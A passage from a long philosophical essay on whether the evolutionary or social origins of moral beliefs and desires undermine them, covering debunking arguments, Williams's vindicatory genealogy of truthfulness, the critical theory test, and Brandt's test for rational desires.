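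He illustrates it with an imaginary island where a spear-maker called Giol changes the shape of his spearpoints because he finds the new shape beautiful. The new shape also happens to be unusually deadly. Giol's people conquer their neighbours, and ten generations later everyone on the island descends from them and uses the same design. The design spread because it was deadly, not because it was beautiful, but the craftsmen still make it because they think it beautiful. An anthropologist who knew only why the design had spread would be wrong to conclude that beauty played no part in why they made it.

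Moral beliefs might be similar. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that an ability to recognise ethical truths and a readiness to act on them could have spread because the resulting behaviour was useful. Each person with the ability would still have acted because she saw what was right.

Mogensen's objection does not show that anybody has this ability. Gilbert Harman had already raised doubts about it without relying on evolution. If you see some youths setting fire to a cat, you judge immediately that they are doing wrong, but Harman thought we could explain your judgement without assuming that the act really is wrong. Whether he was right is a question about near causes, and Mogensen's point is that we cannot answer it by appealing to natural selection. Mogensen accepts that his objection does not defeat Street's dilemma, since her worry is how lucky we would have to be for selection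 to have favoured true beliefs, but he rejects her argument for other reasons.

*The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* argues that natural selection does not explain any individual's moral beliefs in a way that could discredit them. In an example it takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, a school admits children to a classroom only if they can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but it doesn't explain how any of the children learned to read. Similarly, selection explains why the world contains many devoted mothers and few indifferent ones, but not how a particular mother became devoted.

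Karen Neander and others think selection does help explain the traits of individuals, because it affects which genes their ancestors had to pass on. *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* (2021) also argues that the objection rests on a mistaken view of selection and how it bears on justification. In any case, an admission rule can be evidence about Katie even though it taught her nothing. If the school had chosen children by height, her being in the room would give us no reason to think she can read.

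### Remote causes as evidence

In *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, Levy and Levy (2016) use this kind of evidence to repair the debunking argument. They agree with Mogensen that facts about remote causes do not strictly imply anything about near ones. But we inherit many of our near processes from our ancestors, so what shaped our ancestors can make some accounts of those processes more likely than others.

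Their example is Swainson's thrush, which breeds in the colder parts of North America and winters in Central and South America. Suppose we learned that its migration evolved when the climates of North and Central America were much more alike. The birds would then be unlikely to follow a rigid instruction to fly from north to south and back. More plausibly, they would detect differences in climate and adjust their route, and we would have learned this about living birds from their evolutionary history.

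The repaired argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection explains why our ancestors tended to form the moral beliefs they did.
2. Selection would not have favoured ways of forming moral beliefs that track the truth.
3. So our ancestors' moral beliefs were generally off track.
4. We inherited our ways of forming moral beliefs from them.
5. So our own moral beliefs are probably off track too.
6. So our moral beliefs are unjustified.

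The word "probably" in the fifth step is enough to meet Mogensen's objection, but the third step needs the same qualification. Giol was an ancestor who responded to beauty, even though selection on the island did not favour his people for doing so. A debunker therefore has to add that a capacity to track moral truth would be unlikely to arise unless selection favoured it. Street argues for this by comparing such a capacity to the eye.

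Levy and Levy raise another difficulty themselves. Many evolved traits vary with the environment, although people often assume that whatever we inherit is fixed. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but it has about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and only about 750 at 30°C. Even if selection gave us fairly specific moral tendencies without regard to their truth, people in the right surroundings might bring their judgements closer to the truth.

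However, flexibility alone does not make our moral judgements respond to moral truth, as an objectivist needs them to. The fly's eye is flexible too, but it responds to temperature. Mayr describes two young birds that show both the benefit and the risk of flexibility. A cowbird raised in a warbler's nest seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. The gosling can learn something that the cowbird does not need to learn, but it can also learn it wrongly. The man who grew up in a feud also had a flexible mind, which let his elders teach him whom to hate.

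The strength of the evidence also depends on the account of how morality evolved. In a later paper, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Levy and Levy doubt that either Street's or Joyce's account is plausible, and think that debunkers are unlikely to find a better one among similar accounts.

Some philosophers think the distinction between near and remote causes cannot support Mogensen's objection. In their view, the two kinds of cause complement each other in a single explanation, so moral truth cannot be in the near part and absent from the remote part. If our ancestors helped one another because they saw that it was right, and selection favoured the helpers, then moral truth played a part in the history of selection. An objectivist who says this has to answer Street's arguments against it. Biologists have related complaints. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues,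 in *More on how and why*, think the distinction is still useful but has misled many people into thinking that an individual's development is irrelevant to evolution. Shan (2024), in *The Debate over Proximate and Ultimate Causation in Biology*, reports that after sixty years some critics want to abandon the distinction.

These complaints are a problem for anyone who treats near and remote causes as entirely separate. They are less damaging to Mogensen, who also calls the two complementary. He needs only the weaker claim that we can know why selection favoured a belief without knowing everything that produces it.

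### When the history adds nothing

O'Neill (2015), in *Which Causes of Moral Beliefs Matter?*, argues that anyone who wants to assess moral beliefs by their causes should start with the near ones. Let R be the claim that a person's way of forming beliefs is reliable. Let N be a complete description of that process and the circumstances in which she uses it, and let H be its remote history. Then

P(R given N and H) = P(R given N).

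Once we know N, learning H does not change the probability of R. Philosophers and statisticians say that N "screens off" H from R. Two clocks that are identical in every part and hang in the same room keep equally good time, whoever made them.

The history does matter to someone who knows N only in part. O'Neill imagines two women who have each learned a way of doing mathematics, Juana from a reputable textbook and Marta from a local mystic who mostly teaches falsehoods. If this is all we know, we should trust Juana more. But Marta was lucky and learned a reliable method, as we would find if we examined the method itself.

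Invented figures show how the history loses its importance. Suppose that nine in ten people who learn from the textbook end up with a reliable method, and that one in ten who learn from the mystic do. A reliable method gets 95% of sums right and an unreliable one gets 50%. Both women do the same sums and get every one right.

| Sums done, all correct | P(Juana's method is reliable) | P(Marta's method is reliable) | Difference |
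|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.984 | 0.432 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.733 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.014 |

Before the test, their teachers are all we have to go on. After ten sums, it hardly matters who taught them.

Nobody has anything like a complete description of how the mother forms her beliefs about what she owes her daughter, so their history can still be informative. O'Neill reaches a similar conclusion in a doctoral dissertation on beliefs about how to distribute resources fairly. The near causes of those beliefs are consistent with their tracking the truth, but their evolutionary origins suggest we have no reason to think they do.

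Screening off applies to reliability, but some theories of justification require something else. Michael Bergmann holds that a belief is justified only if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce true beliefs. On one common account, a mechanism's function is whatever selection favoured it for. Mogensen notes that if we combine these views, our moral beliefs might be unjustified just because selection did not shape our moral psychology for accuracy. Two people with identical minds could then differ in whether their beliefs are justified, solely because of their ancestry. This result is rather odd, and someone deciding whether to trust her own judgement would probably care more about how reliable it is.

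### Marking the sums

We could test Marta because we already knew the right answers to the sums. From a complete description of the mother's brain, we could learn which cells are active when she thinks of her daughter and what she will conclude about the orthodontist, but not whether that conclusion is correct. To call the process reliable, we need some standard of value to compare its results with, and N does not supply one, even though it screens off the history.

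Shafer-Landau likewise argues in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* that debunkers must already know many truths about a subject to know that an influence tends to distort people's beliefs about it.

O'Neill tries to assume as little about value as possible. One of O'Neill's examples is disgust, which spreads easily from one thing to another and is then hard to remove. People refuse juice stirred with a sterilised cockroach. If they feel disgust at a group of outsiders, they may come to feel it at the group's customs and symbols too, whatever these are. O'Neill argues that wrongness, if there is such a thing, surely doesn't spread so easily, so disgust is a poor guide to it. Some psychologists dispute how much disgust affects moral judgement.

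The other example is sympathy. O'Neill assumes that it can help us reach true moral beliefs only by showing us who is in pain, but it often fails to show us this. White participants in one experiment tended to think that black people felt less pain, and some soldiers have risked their lives to rescue robots.

The assumptions are modest, but they are still assumptions about value, and they are more useful for finding faults than for showing that a process is reliable. O'Neill doubts that we could establish with confidence, from features of our psychology, that we track moral truth. The mother can still find a fault in her sympathy. It responds at once to a cry from the next room but barely to a sick child she has never met, so if it is supposed to detect suffering, it is missing a case. She can work this out without knowing anything about natural selection, provided she accepts that a stranger's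 suffering matters.

### What selection favoured and what the mother wants

People sometimes describe the remote cause of a motivation as its real, hidden aim. On this view, a mother thinks she loves her daughter but really wants to spread her own genes.

Black-headed gulls quickly remove broken eggshells from their nests. Mogensen explains that the white lining of the shells attracts predators. Ancestors that removed the shells lost fewer chicks, so biologists say that gulls do it "in order to" protect their young. The phrase means only that selection favoured the behaviour because it had that effect. A gull need not think about predators. Mayr adds that an individual animal can act with a purpose but a historical process such as natural selection cannot, so the gull cannot have inherited a purpose from it.

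In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce people who want only to reproduce. Genes spread according to a single criterion, reproductive fitness, which is roughly how many copies of themselves they leave. Yet nobody had an exact concept of it before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky describes this criterion as having splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". Humans want sugar, music, status and knowledge, love their sons and daughters, and happily use contraception.

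Yudkowsky argues that animals evolved to want things like food, rather than fitness itself, because simple brains cannot plan far ahead. An animal cannot work out that eating sugary food in autumn will help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer, but if sugary food tastes good, it will look for more. Selection therefore produced many separate rewards that usually went along with reproduction. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already wanted. Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent creature could in principle want only fitness, and eat because it had worked out that starving would prevent it from reproducing. But evolution would have had to rebuild the whole system of motivation to produce such a creature, and adding the ability to plan was a much smaller change.

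Parental love is one of these separate desires. An adoptive mother gets up in the night for a child who is not related to her. If parents wanted to spread their genes, she would have no reason to do so, and a mother paying for her child's braces might do better to spend the money on having another baby.

Selection can still shape a feeling in surprising detail. Crawford and colleagues (1989) asked Canadian adults to imagine the deaths of children of different ages and estimate which would cause a parent the greatest sense of loss. According to *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, the estimates rose until just before adolescence and then fell. They correlated fairly strongly with how many children a Canadian of each age could expect to have, and almost perfectly with the same figures for the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people in southern Africa. Two curves that both rise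 and then fall will tend to correlate anyway, and the participants were imagining grief rather than feeling it. But if the result is right, it is evidence against the idea that parents secretly calculate their chances of having grandchildren, because that calculation should use the figures for Canada, where they live. In *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary*, Yudkowsky says that he would be very disturbed to learn that parents did not grieve for a child they believed to be sterile.

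People sometimes have hidden aims. A father might pay for his son's brace mainly to impress the neighbours while telling himself that it is for the boy. That aim would be a near cause, and the evidence for it would come from his own behaviour, such as whether he loses interest when nobody will notice the teeth. Kin selection is not evidence that the mother has such an aim. She could still decide to pursue what natural selection favours, as the economist Robin Hanson proposes, but she would be adopting an aim she didn't have before.

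## When a history speaks for a value

Debunkers use a belief's history against it, but a history can also be reassuring. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought we should trust the beliefs that come naturally to us, such as the belief that there is a world outside our minds. Some philosophers of his time trusted reason but doubted the senses. Reid replied in 1764 that both came "out of the same shop" and from the same maker, so anyone who suspected one should suspect the other. He believed the maker was a benevolent God, who would have no reason to give people deceptive faculties. He similarly explained parental affection as God's provision for infants, who would otherwise die.

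Reid did not think he could prove that his faculties were reliable, because he would have had to use them in the proof. He compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. But people who already believed in God had a good reason to trust a natural belief or affection, since they thought it came from God.

Darwin's theory of natural selection explains why infants have devoted parents at least as well as Reid's God does, but natural selection is not benevolent. If Street is right, it gives us reason to trust our eyes but not our values. Philosophers who want a history to support a value therefore now mostly try to show that the value meets a need, rather than that it came from a trustworthy maker.

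### Resentment or need

A genealogy is an account of how a belief, concept or value came about, offered to help assess it. The name comes from Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), which gives an unsettling history of morality. *Genealogy beyond Debunking* (Prescott-Couch, 2023) summarises the book's best-known part. In an older morality, the strong called themselves good and their inferiors bad. Priests who resented the strong reversed this judgement, so that the strong were now evil. The new morality spread because it let powerless people look down on their masters and treat their own weakness as a choice, for example by describing their inability to take revenge as forgiveness.

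Bernard Williams explains why Nietzsche's account of morality is so unsettling (Williams 2002, *Truth and Truthfulness*). Nietzsche traces morality to hatred and resentment, which morality itself condemns. The process also had to be unconscious, because nobody could come to accept morality while admitting that these feelings had led them to it.

Prescott-Couch doubts the common reading that Nietzsche meant to debunk our moral beliefs. Nietzsche's rival Paul Rée had already explained morality without appealing to moral truths. He suggested that people praised unselfish acts for being useful and so came to think well of them. If Nietzsche only wanted an explanation of that kind, he had no need to quarrel with Rée's. Nietzsche also preferred the masters' values, though the masters presumably believed that theirs were objective too. On Prescott-Couch's reading, he objected to the new morality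 because it expressed bad traits of character and did harm. Nietzsche wrote in a notebook that however unflattering their origins, moral valuations are now forces in the world and have their value as forces.

David Hume gave a more favorable account of justice, tracing respect for property to ordinary self-interest and limited sympathy in people who would all do better under stable rules. Williams points out that we can accept this account and still respect justice as much as before, or more if we had suspected that justice must either come from another world or be nothing at all. He calls such a genealogy "vindicatory".

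### How a group might come to value truth

Williams's own example is truthfulness. He imagines a small group of people who share a language but have no writing and little technology. A woman on a hill can see a fire that people in the valley cannot. She can see it only because of where she is, which Williams calls a "purely positional advantage". Everyone sometimes has this kind of advantage, so they all gain by pooling what they see. To do this, they need to take care to get their beliefs right, which Williams calls Accuracy, and to say what they believe, which he calls Sincerity.

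However, a person often does better by keeping quiet. Suppose that each day one of twenty people, chosen by luck, finds food for twenty meals. If she tells the others, everyone gets one meal, but if she says nothing, she can eat six before the rest spoils. Each person averages one meal a day if everyone tells, but only 0.3 (six meals every twenty days) if everyone keeps quiet. So the group does better with honest members, but on the day she finds the food, a woman who cares only about eating does better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, as long as nobody finds out.

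The group could punish liars, but often nobody else knows what the woman on the hill saw. The group will do much better if its members care about the truth for its own sake. Truthfulness is therefore useful to them only if they don't treat it as merely useful. Queloz (2022) emphasises in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that this explanation doesn't show the value to be a pretence. A society that has good reason to value truth for its own sake, and the ideas and feelings to make sense of doing so, really does value it that way.

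Those ideas and feelings are necessary because the group's need does not by itself give the woman a reason to speak. Williams rejects the assumption that if communication in general requires honesty, everyone always has a reason to be honest. Something else has to make honesty matter to her, perhaps a sense of honour or the wish to deserve her friends' trust. These motives vary from one society to another, so Williams thinks an invented story can explain only part of why honesty matters to people, and we need real history to explain the rest.

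Queloz compares an invented story to the physicist's ideal gas, whose particles have no size and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the idea helps us understand real ones. Garruzzo (2025), in *History and the Will to Power*, objects that Nietzsche and Michel Foucault meant more by "genealogy" than an account of origins, and that recent writers apply the word even to openly hypothetical accounts. This is partly a dispute about a word, but invented and actual histories do differ in what they can show. An invented history can show that truthfulness would be useful to people like us, but not that we have it because it was useful. Williams's argument can survive this limitation, since we still need to rely on what other people tell us.

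### Who is listening

Queloz thinks that a genealogy of this kind connects a value people respect, a more ordinary need that explains it, and the person who hears the explanation. Its conclusion is that if you care about the need, you should care about the value that serves it. Edward Craig, for example, argued that people developed the concept of knowledge because they needed to pick out good informants. This history gives a reason to value the concept only to someone who wants to find good informants, but nearly everyone does.

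Listeners also have expectations about where respectable values come from. Someone who thinks the value of truth must have a source beyond the natural world will find Williams's story deflating. Queloz replies that if we insist on such origins, every value will fail once we look honestly into its history. Since we can't reasonably want that, he argues, we should expect less. But not wanting all our values to fail is a practical reason to lower our expectations, and it doesn't show that the higher expectations were wrong.

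He is more persuasive when he argues that a humble motive need not spoil a finer one. James Watson admitted that he wanted fame when he was looking for the structure of DNA. But he wanted it for finding the real structure, so he still had to care whether he had found it.

We can give a similar account of parental love. Small children need a parent who will get up every time they cry, without first working out whether another child needs her more. A parent who loved her daughter only while doing so was most useful could not give her that security. So a parent's partiality, like truthfulness, has to be more than a means if it is to be useful. Anyone who wants children to be well looked after has a reason to be glad that parents feel this way.

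This supports getting up in the night better than it supports paying the orthodontist, because a child can feel secure with crooked teeth. Queloz adds that once we know what a value does for us, we can see where it should do more. If the point of parental devotion is that children get the care they need, the mother has a reason to worry about a sick child whose parents can't afford a doctor.

### The critical theory test

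A practice can also meet the needs of the people who run it at everyone else's expense. Williams wanted a way to tell when people accept an unequal arrangement only because those who benefit have the power to make them accept it. He started from the principle that coercion cannot make itself legitimate. But rejecting a belief merely because a powerful person caused it would be a case of the genetic fallacy. By that reasoning, children should doubt everything they learn at school.

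He therefore proposes checking whether the people who hold a belief would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. He calls this the critical theory test, after a tradition of social criticism that began in Frankfurt.

Imagine a town where men own the businesses, run the council and decide what the school and the church teach. Girls learn that husbands should control the family's money and mothers should give up paid work. Most of the women grumble about this but think it is fair, and bring up their daughters to think so too. Adapting Williams's steps, they might reason as follows:

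1. We believe that this arrangement is just.
2. We believe it only because the men who run the town had us taught it.
3. Those men are in a position to tell us what is just only if the arrangement is just, because it is what gives them their authority.
4. We can easily explain why they would believe and teach this even if it were false.

The men may be sincere. But if the women had only the men's word that the arrangement is just, they now have no good reason to believe it. The same men had them taught arithmetic, but the test doesn't undermine their trust in it, because nobody has an obvious motive for teaching false sums and the girls learned to check the answers themselves. The test also allows a woman in this town to stop believing that mothers belong at home and still think that she owes more to her daughter than to a stranger.

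Someone who uses the test has to ask what other support a belief has, as well as who taught it. Otherwise the test may seem to condemn too much. For example, schools in democracies teach that democracy is just, and the officials who run those schools get their authority from democracy. But citizens can usually read democracy's critics and compare it with other systems, so they don't have to take the officials' word.

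The test's effect also depends on what the women already value. A woman who thought that the strong are entitled to teach whatever suits them could accept all four steps and keep her belief. The history of the belief would not persuade her unless she also accepted that the powerful cannot justify their power by appealing to beliefs they taught. The test is so effective because most people do not think as she does.

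### What our ways of thinking do

Srinivasan doubts that a belief's history can show that the belief is unjustified. She thinks a critic's strongest argument is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the way we formed a belief could not easily have led us to a false one. A critic might say that her feminism is unsafe because a different education would have given her different politics. She would answer that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught. She formed her views by reflecting on women's experiences, including her own, and thinks this is a better method than her opponents'. The critic will say that this answer assumes feminism is true. But he also has to decide what her method was, and he can't do that without assuming that she lacks the knowledge she claims to have.

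She adds that the critic's principle, that knowledge must be safe, has a history too. People are much more likely to believe it if they studied philosophy at Oxford in recent years. If such influences undermine beliefs, they undermine the critic's principle too. She develops this objection in her earlier paper *The Archimedean Urge*.

Even so, someone who keeps her beliefs has to think she was lucky in her history. This is sometimes easy to believe. William Paley, who argued that living things must have a designer, died four years before Darwin was born, and we are lucky to have come later. We can be fairly sure Darwin's evidence would have persuaded him. Srinivasan is less sure she could persuade a sincere Catholic theologian that homosexuality is permissible. She thinks she can still be justified in believing she is the lucky one, but this does not help people who have already lost confidence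 in their beliefs.

Srinivasan therefore recommends also using genealogies to find out what our ways of thinking do and whom they serve. Her main example is the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon, who argued that the law of rape reflected men's point of view. It treated the typical rapist as a violent stranger, although women are more often raped by men they know, and it took into account what the man believed about the woman's consent. Feminists campaigned to make people recognise that a husband can rape his wife. People can change the concepts that others have made, and so change how everyone lives, which Srinivasan calls "worldmaking". She does not think it is easy, because the people who stand to lose by a new description have to be persuaded to accept it.

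The philosopher John Tasioulas objects to a genealogy of this sort by the historian Samuel Moyn, who suggests that talk of human rights has helped powerful states justify intervening abroad. Tasioulas says we might as well complain that justice and love have not done enough to change the world. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is claiming that people talk so much about human rights partly because doing so helps the powerful. On her reading, he is not blaming the ideal for its misuse. If Moyn is right, we have good reason to watch how governments use the phrase, but that does not make torture any less wrong.

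A critic who calls an effect oppressive is also making a value judgement. Jürgen Habermas and Nancy Fraser had objected that Foucault's histories of power gave no reason to resist it. Lorenzini (2020), in *On possibilising genealogy*, answers that such histories can also record how people resisted in the past, which shows that we could live differently and commits us to continuing their struggles. Such a record does show that resistance is possible, but we need some other way to decide whose side to take, because slave owners resisted abolition and nobody should continue their struggle.

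*Out of the Fly-Bottle* (Ratcliffe, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, tries to dissolve the anxiety altogether. It begins with a Christian girl who meets a Hindu classmate and realises that she would have shared her classmate's beliefs if she had grown up in that family. Ratcliffe argues that our beliefs, concepts and values could not mean anything without a contingent history of this kind. In Ratcliffe's view, we expect them to have a firmer basis only because unequal societies make their own institutions look natural and fixed, so the anxiety is really a social problem. This may explain why a contingent history should not alarm us in general. But the girl still has to decide what to believe about God, and Ratcliffe accepts that some histories plainly do undermine beliefs.

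### Winning the argument

Williams thinks a history can also vindicate an outlook if people who held the old outlook and people who hold the new one both have reason to see the change as an improvement. Science meets this condition, he thinks, because a later theory can explain why the earlier one seemed right. In his view liberalism does not, because the liberals and the defenders of the old French monarchy shared no aim that liberal ideas served better, so the liberals' victory did not come from winning an argument.

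Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, objects that he treats physics and liberalism differently. He compares modern physics with Newton's, but not with supernatural outlooks whose followers would have had no reason to welcome it. Liberalism can also be compared with a close predecessor, since a liberal who supported empire might well have seen reason to accept a liberalism that opposed it.

Longworth (2021), in *Vindicating Reasons*, argues that the idea of a vindicating history leads to a regress. If a belief is vindicated only by reasons that people had before they held it, those reasons seem to need vindication by still earlier ones. Either this never ends, or some beliefs are in good standing without a vindicating history. Williams might end the regress at beliefs that nobody could fail to have, perhaps about basic human needs. Longworth replies that a belief isn't true just because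 we can't doubt it, and that we can know things other people have never believed.

A history can settle a claim about the past. Longworth borrows the case of a community in the Peruvian Andes that has disputed who owns some pastures since the sixteenth century. Old men who could not read took boys up to the land and showed them where the boundaries ran. If the community owned the pastures then and never legally gave them up, it still owns them. But values are rarely claims about the past, and some reasons for a value may be visible only to people who already hold it. Before her daughter was born, the mother may have had no idea why anyone would find a baby so absorbing. Failing to find earlier reasons for her devotion would not settle whether she has any now. She may see reasons she could not see before, but a recruit to a cult may also say that he understood only after he joined.

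### When the need has gone

Showing that a value meets a need is also a weaker defence than it seems. The man who grew up in a feud could tell a story very like Williams's. In a valley without police, people hesitate to attack a family that avenges its dead. The threat works only if enemies believe that the family will take revenge even when doing so harms them and does no good. So the family's members have to value revenge for its own sake.

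This may be a good explanation of the code, but the code protected one family by endangering another, and both would have been safer if neither had lived by it. To use the story as a defence, we would have to judge that the protection was worth the danger and show that nothing else could have provided it. Once the valley has police and courts, they provide that protection, but the man may hate the neighbours as much as ever.

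A value may also have more than one source. *Nietzschean Genealogy and Philosophical Methodology* (Prescott-Couch, 2025) describes genealogies that show a set of values to be fragmented, because its parts arose separately or because people adopted some of them in reaction against others. Looking for a single function that explains them all is therefore risky. Different sources do not always produce conflict, and Prescott-Couch notes that we learn about the physical world from our senses, from teachers and from YouTube without much trouble. But the mother's partiality could easily be a mixture. Her wish to comfort her daughter may respond to a child's need for care, while her wish for straight teeth may come more from concern about what the neighbours think, in which case a defence of the first wish would not apply to the second.

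A value also keeps its worth when it loses its function. Williams thinks the value of truthfulness always goes beyond its usefulness, and historians try hard to get the facts right about people whose lives no longer affect anyone's safety or food. When the mother's daughter is forty, she won't need anyone to get up for her in the night, but nobody would think her mother should then stop loving her.

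## Desires that were formed badly

A debunker complains that someone would have held her belief whether or not it was true. Desires, such as the mother's wish to go to her daughter when she hears her cry out, are neither true nor false, so this complaint doesn't quite apply to them. Yet people think that some desires have bad origins, such as a craving that comes from an advertisement or a servant's wish for nothing better than service. If something is wrong with these desires, it must be something other than falsehood.

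### Desires that rest on beliefs

Hume thought that a desire could be irrational only because of a belief that accompanied it. Hubin (1991) explains in *Irrational Desires* that, for Hume, a desire does not represent anything, so it cannot misrepresent anything. For example, a man may want to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires. His desire is irrational only because his belief is, and he should lose the desire when he stops believing in vampires.

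Hubin calls a desire derivative if another desire and some belief together motivate it, and basic if no other desire motivates it. A thirsty woman wants to turn on the tap because she wants a drink and thinks the tap will supply one. The distinction depends on how her desires are related now, whatever first caused them. If she associates taps with cool drinks for long enough, she might come to want to turn on taps for its own sake. That desire would be basic, even though it grew out of a derivative one.

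The mother has desires of both kinds. She wants her daughter to have a brace partly because she believes crooked teeth will cause trouble later. If the orthodontist told her they wouldn't, she would lose that reason for wanting the brace. But she wants her daughter to be happy for its own sake, and no discovery about teeth could show that this was a mistake.

A desire that rests on a false belief may still be rational. Parfit (2001) gives the example of a man who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to want to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump. If he got the belief from a drunk in the corridor, we might call it irrational as well as false. But if he has since smelt smoke, it no longer matters that he first heard it from a drunk, because the rationality of his belief depends on the evidence he has now.

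Hubin thinks Hume's argument was too quick. People can act irrationally without any irrational belief, like a gambler who knows that each bet is independent of the last but bets as if it weren't. We can also criticise a desire for its effects. Wanting to watch the late show every night is irrational if it ruins things the viewer cares about more. But Hubin argues that a basic desire is never irrational apart from its effects, so a person always has some reason to act on one.

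The hardest case for this view is Hume's own example of someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Most people think there is something badly wrong with that preference. An objectivist can explain the fault as a failure to want what is worth wanting. Whether or not we accept objectivism, we can object to the preference without knowing how he came to have it.

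### Relief that the pain is over

In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) discusses a preference that most of us share and that involves no false belief. He imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. Patients have to cooperate with the surgeon, so they cannot have an anaesthetic, and afterwards the staff give them a drug that makes them forget the pain. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she can't remember which. Parfit would hope that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday.

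Parfit would have the same preference even if he remembered the pain. He would rather remember five hours of pain yesterday, with none to come, than remember two hours and have another hour ahead of him. He would therefore prefer a life with five hours of pain to one with three.

We might defend our preference for pain to be in the past rather than the future by saying that worrying about the past is pointless, because we can't affect it. Parfit replies that prisoners who can't prevent their torture this afternoon will still be greatly relieved when it is over. Evolution explains the preference better than it defends it. Creatures that worried as much about past pain as about future pain would be distracted from the pain they could still avoid.

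Parfit thinks such an explanation does not show whether the preference is justified, but does remove the support the preference might seem to get from being so common, as with widely shared moral beliefs.

Kahane thinks this concedes too little, because the explanation can also undermine our own belief that the preference is justified if that belief rests only on an intuition. His argument, like other arguments that evolution misses the truth about value, depends on objectivism.

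Kahane's point seems right in general, but here we have more evidence than an intuition. Parfit notices that we react differently to the past pain of people we love than to our own. He imagines that he is an exile and hears that his dying mother faces months of pain that no drug can relieve. The next day he learns that the pain has already happened and that she is dead. He thinks he would be only slightly less distressed, if at all. This is a problem for the view that pain stops mattering once it is past.

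On the other side, someone might argue that past pain matters less because time really passes. Parfit was inclined to reject that view of time, as he says in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), and he thought rejecting it supports caring equally about past and future experiences. We can assess these arguments without knowing where the preference came from. A patient who accepted all the arguments against the preference might still be relieved to hear that his operation was yesterday, and his relief would not be a false belief.

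### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to separate rational desires from irrational ones without relying on any values. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed asking whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly brought the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. He counted the desire as rational if it would survive this and irrational otherwise.

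Brandt called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though it doesn't require a therapist. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt ruled out rewards, punishments, relaxation exercises, words such as "good" and the influence of anyone's prestige, because any of these might bring in someone else's values. In Hubin's example, a couple who want children should picture the dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles. If they would still want a child after doing this often enough, their desire is rational.

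Brandt thought that we learn many of our desires by association and can unlearn some of them by noticing differences we had overlooked. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes four kinds of origin that Brandt thought could make a desire fail his test. The table's last column adds what might be wrong with each kind of desire now.

| Origin | Example | Possible present fault |
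|---|---|---|
| False belief | A student wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be rich | His parents care more about whether he is happy |
| Advertising or culture | A man dislikes the idea of a job with low prestige | He has never tried it and might enjoy it |
| Untypical examples | A dog once bit a woman, and she now avoids all dogs | Most dogs don't bite |
| Early deprivation | A man who grew up poor keeps trying to get richer | He already has more money than he can use |

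In each case, the history suggests where to look for a fault, but we could find the fault without it. We can know that most dogs don't bite without knowing anything about the woman's childhood. Brandt's definition doesn't mention childhood either. If another woman had been nervous of dogs from birth, and the facts would calm both women equally, he would have to call both fears irrational.

One objection is that a desire can survive the test just because it is too firmly fixed to change. Brandt acknowledged that people learn some desires so early and firmly that no amount of reflection would remove them, and he accepted that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. An alcoholic may have lost his family, his job and his friends, know exactly why, and still want to drink. Sennett adds that the facts have no effect on the desires of some people with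 severe psychosis, so Brandt would have to call all their desires rational.

The man who grew up in a feud might likewise keep hating the children in the next valley no matter how vividly he pictured their lives. Piper doubts that reflection would weaken desires that come from deprivation either. A rich man who thinks about his childhood poverty may congratulate himself on his success and want even more money.

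A desire can also fail the test for a bad reason. Hubin imagines wanting tripe for dinner, but he would lose his appetite if he repeatedly pictured where tripe comes from. That doesn't seem like a reason not to eat it. Similarly, a man might not want to spend his life with his wife if he knew every thought she had ever had, but he will never know them all. Squeamishness or insecurity would make these desires disappear, and neither has much bearing on whether to act on them.

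Hubin concludes that we should ask whether a desire *should* survive the facts, rather than whether it would. The question is easy to answer for a derivative desire. If an investor wants shares in a company only to make money, she should stop wanting them when she learns that the price is about to crash. But a basic desire doesn't depend on a further desire. To say that the alcoholic's craving should have disappeared, or that the appetite for tripe should have survived, we need the kind of standard Brandt was trying to avoid.

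Brandt also wanted to replace talk about what is good with talk about what people would rationally desire. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objects that Brandt changes the meaning of "good" but still expects people to use the word to decide what to want, choose and pursue. Adopting the new definition would therefore change how the professor runs his life as well as how he talks. He can reasonably ask why the desires he would have after such therapy should determine where he lives.

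In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper argues that Brandt has really given us a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. Even that seems to credit Brandt with too much, since his test would count the alcoholic's craving as healthy.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says they are sour and stops wanting them. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) made the fox the standard example of someone with an adaptive preference, which people form when they unconsciously adjust what they want to what they think they can get.

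Richard Holton points out in a preface to Elster's book that the fable is slightly misleading. The fox falsely believes the grapes are sour, so we can criticise his new preference for resting on that belief. But he might have stopped wanting the grapes without believing anything false about them. This case is harder, because his desires now fit the world and he has made no mistake about it.

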